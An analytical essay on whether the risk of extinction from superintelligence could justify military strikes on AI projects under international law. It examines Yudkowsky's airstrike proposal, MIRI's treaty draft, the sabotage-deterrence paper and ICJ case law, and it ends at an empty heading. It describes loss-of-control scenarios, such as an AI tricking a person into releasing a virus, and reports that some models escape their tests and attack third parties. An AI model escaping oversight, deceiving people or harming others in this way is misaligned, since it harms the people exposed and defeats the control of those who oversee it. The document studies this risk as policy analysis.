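# The extinction risk from superintelligence as a justification for military force

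## What is the claim, and which rules on the use of force does it meet?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would substantially exceed humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, though many AI laboratories say they want to build it. Some researchers fear that an ASI would escape human control and that everyone would die as a result. A few people conclude from this that if someone is about to build an ASI and will not stop, other states would be justified in using force to stop them.

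The best-known version of the claim dates from March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME magazine that states should be willing to enforce an international halt by destroying a rogue data center by airstrike. MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence and, if necessary, disrupt any projects that continue.

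International law has rules, known as the *jus ad bellum*, on when a state may use force against another. No court has ruled on a strike against an AI project and lawyers have published little about one, so anyone judging the legality of such a strike has to apply these general rules, which states agreed on without this case in mind.

### The claim in steps

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

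1. If anyone, anywhere, builds an ASI with methods like today's, it may kill everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building it.
2. The builder will not stop of its own accord.
3. Peaceful means, such as persuasion, side payments and sanctions, will not stop the builder in time.
4. Therefore other states may use force to stop it.

The first premise softens the thesis of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by replacing "would" with "may". This makes the argument better because the reader has to accept less. The reasoning behind the premise starts from how developers make AI systems. Scher and colleagues explain that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, rather than anyone writing the system's behavior line by line. No one can tell from these weights why the system made a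 particular choice or how it will act in a situation unlike its training. A system far more capable than humans and with goals of its own might then kill them on purpose, for instance to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues offer intuitions for why developers are far from guaranteed to solve this problem, which the field calls alignment, but do not claim to prove that they will fail.

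The second premise rests on competition. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. But pressure to keep going does not amount to a refusal to stop. The same employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together, which suggests that at least some builders would stop if their rivals did.

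The third premise is the hardest to establish in advance. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states, using economic sanctions on reluctant ones. If they are right, force would matter only for the few states that still stayed out, and a government that wanted to use force would have to show that sanctions and offers had failed, or were bound to fail, with the particular builder it meant to attack.

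The three premises alone do not justify military force. A strike would also have to work without causing something as bad as what it prevents, and some rule would have to permit force against this kind of danger. That rule could come from the law of self-defense, a treaty, the UN Security Council or morality, each of which sets different conditions.

### Loss of control and rival domination

People who worry about ASI and war often have two different dangers in mind.

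One threat is loss of control, in which an ASI escapes its makers and harms everybody. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, imagines an AI much smarter than current ones tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Suppose a laboratory in state A built that AI. A's government neither ordered nor wanted an attack, and the virus would kill A's citizens along with everyone else's.

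The other is the rival-domination threat. Suppose state A keeps its ASI fully under control, uses it to locate and disable state B's nuclear submarines, and then dictates terms to B. Here A has a plan from which it stands to gain, and B is the victim.

The difference matters legally because self-defense is a response to an attack. When the builder is itself a future victim and intends no harm, it is hard to say who is attacking whom. Rival domination fits self-defense better, but only once A moves against B. Until then, A is acquiring a powerful capability, and international law does not generally forbid states from arming themselves unless they have agreed to a limit.

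It matters for the third premise too. Evidence and diplomacy could persuade a government that would itself die in the disaster, because it has every reason to stop once it believes the danger is real. But a government that expects to dominate its rivals may well carry on precisely because it understands the danger to them.

The stakes also differ. Scher and colleagues class wars, misuse by malicious actors and extreme concentrations of power as catastrophes that humanity could probably survive, and they link extinction only to humans losing control of AI systems. An advocate of force therefore cannot combine the hostile intent from rival domination with the eight billion deaths from loss of control into one case. Governments would probably fear both at once, though, and a state under attack would have little reason to believe that the attacker was acting for humanity.

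### How likely do informed people think extinction is?

The newest large survey of researchers is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the survey results, reports answers to the general question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

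Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view among these researchers as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question was broader than that, so someone who expects humans to survive as powerless dependants of machines could answer 10% while putting extinction itself much lower. The answers also vary with small changes in phrasing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Only about 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and the surveyors think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

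Professional forecasts are lower. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer under two assumptions. If AI progress is slow and the technology remains a capable assistant, the chance is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Extinction would be an extreme case of such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability. A permanent loss of human power without deaths would not count, so these forecasts and the AI Impacts answers measure partly different things.

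Other polls give mixed results. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, but almost 70% thought that superintelligence would first need a technological breakthrough. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are mostly not worried about an existential threat. Portfolio reports that in what appears to be the same survey, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation day to day.

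Individual estimates run much higher and much lower than the medians:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he gave this as a personal view and considers the risk from today's models low.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while saying that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* recounts.
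- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
- Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and worries more about a few actors controlling AI, according to TVW.

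Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and another skeptic, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that she doesn't think the claims about extinction are. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, objected to the popular scenario of an engineered virus. He said that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced step ruins the whole thing. Xing's point counts against the virus scenario more than against extinction in general, because believers in the danger do not claim to know which method a superintelligence would use. But Khlaaf's objection is then harder to answer, because a prediction that doesn't specify a method is harder to disprove.

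People who fear extinction from AI grew more worried during 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November Christiano had joined OpenAI's board and, speaking for himself, thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats such short horizons as an outlier even among people who fear extinction. The same article describes a November report by the evaluation group METR, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from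 AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A government that wanted to justify a strike would also have difficulty producing evidence, since companies hold much of it.

This evidence supports the word "may" in the first premise but not "will", and half of the surveyed researchers gave odds below 10%. Defenders of the claim can reply that the exact figure hardly matters, because even a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths. That is a serious reply, but it uses the wrong probability, because the surveys concern AI development as a whole, often over many decades. A government deciding whether to bomb a particular data center would need to know how much danger that project adds, given what other builders are doing, and the published figures do not measure that.

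### The ban on force and its exceptions

The United Nations Charter of 1945 is a treaty that binds practically every state. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the UN. A missile strike on a data center in another country is a use of force, even if a private company owns the building. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be, so an ultimatum that threatens an unlawful strike is also unlawful. The ban does not apply if the government of the territory freely consents, so a state could invite others to help it shut down a laboratory it no longer controlled.

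Lawyers accept two exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The first is self-defense. Under Article 51, states may defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to keep the peace. Other states may help a victim that asks for it, which is called collective self-defense. The ICJ reads "armed attack" more narrowly than "use of force". The second exception is Chapter VII, under which the Security Council may find that a situation threatens the peace and then order sanctions or authorize force. This takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, which lead AI development, can therefore each block action against themselves.

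There is no world legislature, so states make these rules themselves, through treaties and custom. Treaties bind the states that join them. Custom forms when states act consistently in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds states generally. The ICJ hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction and gives advisory opinions to UN bodies. Its judgments bind only the parties to the case, but governments and lawyers treat its interpretations of the Charter as highly authoritative. The ICJ interprets treaties by the ordinary meaning of their words, in context and in light of their purpose. New dangers can change the law, but mostly through what many states do and accept, so one government's sincere alarm is not enough.

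Custom supplies the tests that any claim of self-defense has to pass:

- **Imminence** concerns attacks that have not begun. An attack is imminent if it is about to happen, so that waiting would cost the victim its chance to repel it. Many states accept force at that point (anticipatory self-defense), though some read Article 51 as requiring an attack already under way. Few accept preventive force, which a state uses against a danger that may arise later.
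- **Necessity** means that no peaceful means would stop the attack.
- **Proportionality** limits force to what repelling the attack requires.

The third premise of the claim is that force is necessary in this sense. The plea of necessity is a separate rule, despite its similar name. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in order to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

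These tests give little weight to the strongest part of the argument, the size of the harm. A lawyer first has to identify an armed attack, then ask how near it is and whether anything short of force would stop it, and multiplying deaths by probability does not settle any of these questions.

### Why a strike could be right and unlawful

People can judge whether a single attack is moral by weighing all the facts of that case, but the law has to work as a general rule for governments that judge their own cases, often on secret evidence and with something to gain. If "this project may kill everyone" were enough to permit an attack, a government could use the rule whether it honestly believed this or merely wanted to cripple a competitor. There may therefore be a good reason to keep a prohibition even though breaking it would sometimes be right.

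A strike's legality doesn't settle whether it is morally justified. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without Security Council authorization, an independent international commission on Kosovo judged the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The Security Council could also lawfully authorize a strike that was morally wrong because it would foreseeably kill far more people than the danger warranted.

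A legal duty to prevent extinction does not give states a right to use military force either. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They derive the duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which states should not delay protection against serious harm just because the science is uncertain. Even if this contested argument succeeds, it only establishes that governments owe people regulation. A state that neglects this duty breaks the law, but that failure is not an armed attack on anyone.

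Even a government convinced that it is morally right would owe reparation for an unlawful strike. More dangerously, a large enough strike would itself be an armed attack, so the state with the data center could lawfully fight back under Article 51 and call on its allies to help.

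## What did the 2023 call for airstrikes say, and how was it received?

Yudkowsky's article came out in TIME on March 29, 2023, a week after an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. He thought six months was far too short. In his view, making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could easily take thirty years, and humanity would get only one attempt. Most of the article describes this danger and the halt he wanted. He mentions airstrikes in half a sentence, as the last resort for enforcing the halt.

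### The halt and its enforcement

Yudkowsky's proposal begins with an international agreement to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of this computing, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the United States was trying to prevent a danger to both countries and was not seeking an advantage.

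He also wrote that if intelligence shows "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster, states should fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky writes of the moratorium being "violated", but the target is a state that never joined it and so, in legal terms, can't violate it. He is treating the moratorium as a rule for the whole world, which its members would enforce against everyone. The trigger also comes early, since someone who is still building a GPU cluster has not started training on it, let alone produced an ASI, and such clusters have many harmless uses. The evidence would come from intelligence services, which rarely publish it in full.

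Some readers took "rogue" to mean a reckless company or a terrorist cell rather than a government. The ban on force would still apply in those cases, because the data center would be on some state's territory unless it were on a ship on the high seas.

Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear states would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. The first statement ranks two outcomes, and few people would dispute that a nuclear war with survivors is better than extinction if those were the only choices. The second is about what to do under uncertainty, and agreeing to it is a much bigger commitment. Whether a given chance of nuclear war is worth accepting depends on how likely the training run is to kill everyone and how much a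 strike would reduce that chance. Yudkowsky was close to certain that a sufficiently powerful AI, built under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone, but someone who puts the danger at 10% can agree with his ranking and still reject the risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky based his argument only on the threat of losing control of AI. He wrote that the technology "can have no true owner" and that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool. On this account, a strike would also save the country whose data center was bombed.

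### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Many people thought Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes, but he replied on Twitter that he had not. He meant that states should destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. That retaliation was the nuclear risk he was willing to run. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

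Yudkowsky also explained why he wanted the threat made in public. Suppose the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster might annihilate them, and Russia starts to build one. Russia might assume that its nuclear weapons will deter any attack, while the allies have already decided to attack anyway. Each side would then misjudge the other, and Yudkowsky thinks that both world wars started from this kind of misunderstanding. If the allies say in advance what they will do, Russia can at least take it into account. He pointed out that this argument holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger, as long as they believe in it and will act on that belief.

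This is good strategic advice, but unless the strike itself would be lawful, the warning that makes it safer also breaches the UN Charter.

Yudkowsky did not dispute that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that declares its intent to strike outsiders "extraordinary". But he wrote that the plan needed this feature because it would not be viable if every country on Earth had to join voluntarily. He thought survival would require such a plan, but he did not expect governments to adopt it, and he expected that everyone would die.

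In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares kept the proposal and wrote that the other powers should first ask a state not to build the data center, then warn it that they will have to destroy the site, and only then act, by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, from the same year, sets out a formal procedure for such measures.

### State force and private violence

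Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered that all politics depends on force and that an honest writer admits it. People who defy a law go to jail, he said, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that works may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He argued that stating these consequences had made it easier for opponents to reply that the halt isn't worth it.

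Yudkowsky also thought "violence" was the wrong word, because it usually means unlawful force. People who reject violence don't usually mean that no one may ever punch a mugger or that the state may not collect taxes. For example, he thinks restrictions on new housing are wrong, but he doesn't endorse shooting a city councilor who enforces them. He granted that lawful force is sometimes wrong and that unlawful force can be right, but still thought the difference matters.

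This argument works well against private attacks on AI companies and their staff, which are crimes practically everywhere, but less well for the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed, because he had already conceded that treaties don't normally bind countries that haven't signed them. To defend the strike as lawful force, he would first have to show that it would be lawful. The strike would still differ from private violence because governments would decide on it together, announce it beforehand and answer for it afterwards.

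Critics worried that a reader who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger could still conclude that private violence is rational. There are good reasons to think this reader would be wrong even if the estimate were right. Private violence would work only if it stopped every developer at once. An arsonist might delay one laboratory for some months, but its competitors would carry on, and governments would become less willing to listen to anyone who shares the arsonist's fears. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan also found that nonviolent resistance campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, but they studied campaigns against governments and occupying powers, so the comparison with AI is loose.

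Someone whose estimate of the extinction risk is far above the expert median may be mistaken, and should hesitate to do anything drastic based on it. Recommending a drastic policy to governments is much less dangerous, because officials will also hear from people with lower estimates before they act.

### The reception

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in 2002 for being ready to preempt existential threats as a last resort. But Yudkowsky put the idea in a mass-market magazine, and within days a reporter raised his article at a White House press briefing.

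Press coverage mostly left out the order of the steps. In 2023 the technology site Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which was the site's phrase, not his. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further and reported that he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that won't stop their research, though he had written no such thing. The headline is easier to defend, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. But it replaces "extinction" with "developing advanced AI", and the two are the same only for someone as certain as he is that advanced AI would cause extinction.

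Vice also objected on moral grounds that Yudkowsky was willing to kill potentially billions of people to prevent something he fears. Nuclear weapons exist and the world has seen what they do, while the AI he worries about might arrive in six years or never. It is fair to demand evidence of the danger, and any government that wanted to order a strike would face the same demand. But a future danger isn't necessarily a small one. Part of the objection is also out of date. In 2023 Vice could dismiss the most advanced systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that imitate language without a mind of their own. By September 2026, TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentioned, almost in passing, American models that frequently escape their tests and attack third parties.

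Vice also objected that the plan ignores how great powers behave. It argued that war would follow if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other's territory, and that neither could persuade the other not to build AI in the first place. The prediction about war is plausible, but Yudkowsky was describing a different case, in which the major powers have already agreed to stop and are dealing with a holdout. If they can't agree, his plan fails before the question of airstrikes comes up in the form he gave it. A nuclear-armed holdout such as Russia would still be a serious problem for his plan.

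Readers disagreed sharply, even within the effective altruism movement, where many people fear AI. One critic, who put the chance of disaster below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" but accepted that it makes sense for someone who puts the chance above 99%. Others thought Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear proliferation.

The sharpest legal objection was that attacking any country that builds a large cluster, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is not treaty enforcement. Defenders drew a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention. They said that if a state refused to join it and openly built such weapons, the members would surely respond, first with diplomacy, then with sanctions and in the end perhaps with force. That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that the convention permits force. The convention lets members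 take complaints about violations to the Security Council, and it gives them no right to use force themselves.

The broader defense, that every serious treaty rests on force, has a similar problem. A country's laws bind everyone on its territory, including people who voted against them, and police enforce them. Most treaties have no armed enforcement and bind only the states that accept them. The comparison with domestic law therefore holds only if some states may legislate for others, which the critics deny.

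Yudkowsky and his defenders also pointed to precedents. In 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and in 2007 they destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither strike led to a general war. But in both cases Israel, which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons, attacked a country that had none, so the strikes are weak evidence of what a nuclear-armed target would do. They also don't settle whether such attacks are legal, and the Security Council condemned the one on Osirak.

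### *Superintelligence Strategy* and deterrence by sabotage

Two years after the TIME article, the idea returned in a form closer to Cold War strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would attack each other's AI projects out of self-interest, with or without a treaty. Their reasoning goes as follows:

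1. One state races toward superintelligence.
2. If it loses control of its AI, it endangers every other state.
3. If it keeps control, it can threaten the survival of its rivals.
4. The rivals lose either way, so they will threaten to sabotage the project and, if the threat fails, carry it out.
5. Since every state knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect cyberattacks on foreign AI data centers, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states agree on which steps count as escalation and build data centers far from cities.

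The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. A nuclear state threatens to hit back after an attack, and missiles in the air are easy to detect. A state trying to stop superintelligence would have to act while its rival is still doing research, and it would need to know how close the rival is. If it can't tell, it may strike a project that was years from success, or wait too long. Sabotage would also have to do enough damage to deter. In one model of attacks on American and Chinese chips, even extensive destruction delayed superintelligence by only about one to five years, and a government could make up much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips.

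The paper draws on both the risk of losing control of superintelligence and the risk of domination by a rival. Combining them makes sense for predicting what governments will do, but a legal justification would have to treat them separately. Even if the prediction that states will sabotage each other is correct, it doesn't give them a legal right to do so.

Not all strategists accept that threatening AI projects would bring stability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also start from the Cold War but draw a different lesson. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, which would discourage conflict without holding back American progress. This is an attractive alternative to bombing if the fear is that a rival will get ahead, but it offers little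 protection against loss of control, because resilience wouldn't help a country if everyone were killed.

### The Stokes report

By the end of 2025, the American policy debate included the use of force against AI projects. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) reported that opinions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans on a wide range of tasks, varied from support for a Manhattan Project to support for "military preemption to ensure no one can build such a capability".

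In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a researcher at CNAS, which published the report, and a former national security official in the Obama administration, examines how AGI would change the competition between the United States and China. He covers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it.

Stokes discusses military strikes in the phases where one state is ahead. He asks what the "laggard state" could do, which might be the United States if China made a surprise breakthrough. The laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option is to destroy data centers with missiles and bombs, possibly before China has AGI. TechRadar quotes him calling this option "the most dangerous", with the highest risk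 of escalation.

Stokes's argument is less of a call for military action than the headlines made it sound. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists to think through the consequences. He makes no forecast, although *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) says he assumes AGI is inevitable. He recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, open diplomatic channels with China about AI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

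Still, he is serious about the preparation. At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. They would also have to choose targets and weapons, and consider the risk of a general war. He justifies stealing China's AGI by citing China's alleged long history of stealing American intellectual property. That history couldn't justify a bombing, because past theft is not an armed attack and destroying a data center would not repel it.

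Stokes relies mainly on the rival-domination threat. Large-scale loss of control is one of five ways he thinks AGI could affect the balance of power, but the case for a strike is about keeping China from reaching AGI first. His own analysis weakens that case, because he argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that has it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power, which may prove unworkable. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. A president might then have to order a strike without knowing whether China was near AGI, or whether AGI would give it much of an advantage.

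Militaries can already hit data centers. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which The Intercept (2026) described as the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centers in military history. Those strikes had nothing to do with superintelligence. Iran was retaliating in an ongoing war with the United States and Israel, whereas a strike on China would start a war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb Chinese data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future.

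TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself. The question is hard for anyone who justifies strikes by the fear that a rival will use AGI to dominate. By that reasoning, China would have the stronger claim today, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the United States is some months ahead.

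## Can building a superintelligence count as an armed attack?

The UN Charter does not define an armed attack. Lawyers' understanding of the term comes largely from a few ICJ cases about rebels, sea mines, missiles and a wall. None of these cases concerned a state that endangered others by building something at home, so they apply to a large training run only by analogy. Still, it is fairly clear that a training run is not an armed attack under current law. Each of the better arguments that it is one overcomes only one of the objections.

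### Force and gravity

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It also mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels in El Salvador. The ICJ (1986) rejected this claim. It held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that states have no right of collective armed response to lesser acts.

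A state can use force without sending its own soldiers. The ICJ found that the United States' arming and training of the contras involved force against Nicaragua, but that giving them money did not. Sending armed bands across a border can even be an armed attack, if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. But supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not an armed attack. The Court said this applied to the flow of arms to El Salvador even at its peak, and even if Nicaragua's government was responsible for it.

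This weakens the case for calling a training run an armed attack. The rebels in El Salvador were using the weapons they received to fight a war, whereas a training run, however large, consists of chips doing calculations in a building and harms nobody abroad while it runs.

Not every government accepts that an attack must be especially grave. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defense, and in a later case the ICJ itself did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough. Extinction would meet any threshold of gravity, but lowering the threshold wouldn't make the training run an armed attack, because the run involves no force.

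### The author of the attack

In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the ICJ described self-defense under Article 51 as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was behind the attacks it wanted to stop, so the Court found that Article 51 did not apply. Many governments reject this narrow reading for terrorist attacks, but it remains the natural place to start.

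Attribution to a state matters here because private companies build the most capable AI. A government isn't legally responsible for everything a laboratory does just because it licenses the laboratory, subsidizes its power supply or buys its models. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found too little evidence to attribute the contras' killings and kidnappings to the United States, even though the United States had armed and trained the contras. Most governments have much looser ties to their AI companies than the United States had to the contras.

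If a government ran the project itself, as supporters of an AI Manhattan Project want, this difficulty would disappear. The others would remain.

### Target, intent and proof

In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, in Kuwaiti waters. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms. The following April, the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. American forces then attacked more platforms, and Iran later sued the United States over both attacks.

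In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ (2003) held that the United States had not shown that it was the victim of an armed attack by Iran. The court reasoned partly that whoever fired a missile that hit one tanker, allegedly from more than 100 kilometers away, could not have aimed it at that particular ship. It also found that nobody had established that Iran laid a mine that damaged another tanker "with the specific intention of harming" American vessels.

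Taken literally, this would mean that the loss-of-control threat does not count as an armed attack, because a laboratory that loses control of its AI has not aimed it at France or anyone else.

The passage on intent is one of the less convincing parts of the case law, however. A state that fires missiles at random into a busy shipping lane surely attacks the ships it hits, and it would be strange if it could avoid responsibility by not aiming. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment, concludes that the Court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defense in general. The Court had been more cautious in *Nicaragua*. Nicaraguan forces had crossed into Honduras and Costa Rica, and the Court said it was difficult to decide whether these incursions were an armed attack because it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motives.

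This more cautious approach uses intent to tell an attack from an accident. That seems more sensible than always requiring intent, but it doesn't help the advocate of a strike much, because an AI escaping against the wishes of everyone in the laboratory would clearly be an accident.

The state that used force also has to prove the facts. The ICJ found the American satellite images of Iranian missile sites too unclear, and it gave no weight to a witness who testified ten years after seeing a missile pass overhead. It discounted press and shipping reports because it couldn't tell where their information came from. Mines with Iranian serial numbers turned up near where the *Samuel B. Roberts* was hit, and the Court called even this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

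A government that bombed a data center could probably prove that the building and its chips existed, but it would find it much harder to prove that the model inside was going to attack anyone.

### Can a vital interest take the place of an attack?

A government might reply that it doesn't care what lawyers call the training run, because its people's survival is at stake. The ICJ dealt with a milder version of this reply in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Rebels based in eastern Congo had been raiding Uganda, and Uganda argued that it had acted in self-defense when its army fought in Congo from September 1998.

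McGuinness (2006) reports in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* that the Court held that Uganda's armed activities between August 1998 and June 2003 violated the ban on force. The Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the raids. It added that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its limits, and that a worried state has other means, in particular the Security Council.

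The rebels Uganda faced were real, but the Court held that a state's own view of what its security requires can't expand its right of self-defence. Human survival matters far more than a secure border, but the ruling makes no exception for more important interests.

The size of the danger counts for little at this stage. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that even strict necessity and proportionality would not have made the American measures lawful, because there had been no armed attack. Likewise, without an armed attack, bombing would not become lawful because a government could show that it was the only way to prevent extinction.

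### Judging by effects

Computer attacks forced lawyers to ask whether an armed attack needs weapons in the ordinary sense, and they usually answer that it doesn't. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of experts restated the international law on cyber operations, uses the test of scale and effects from *Nicaragua*. Harold Koh, while he was legal adviser of the US State Department, said that a cyber operation would count as a use of force if it triggered a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opened a dam above a populated area, or disabled air traffic control so that planes crashed.

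An advocate of strikes can argue that if effects alone determine what counts as an armed attack, a training run that kills everyone would be the largest armed attack in history.

But the test applies to operations against another state, and dangerous consequences alone don't make an activity such an operation. A military programmer who writes malware that could open a dam hasn't carried out an armed attack, however destructive the malware would be, until someone uses it on the dam. Training an AI resembles writing the malware, at least until someone deploys the AI or it escapes.

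A disaster doesn't count as an armed attack just because its effects are terrible. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, fallout drifted across much of Europe, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days. Other governments were furious, but none claimed to have suffered an armed attack.

The effects test would matter if an AI escaped and shut down another country's hospitals and power stations. Nobody could then dismiss the harm as minor just because no bombs had fallen. People who want to strike data centers want to act before then, because they expect that a superintelligence would leave nobody to respond. How early a state may act is a question of imminence.

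### Could the AI itself be the attacker?

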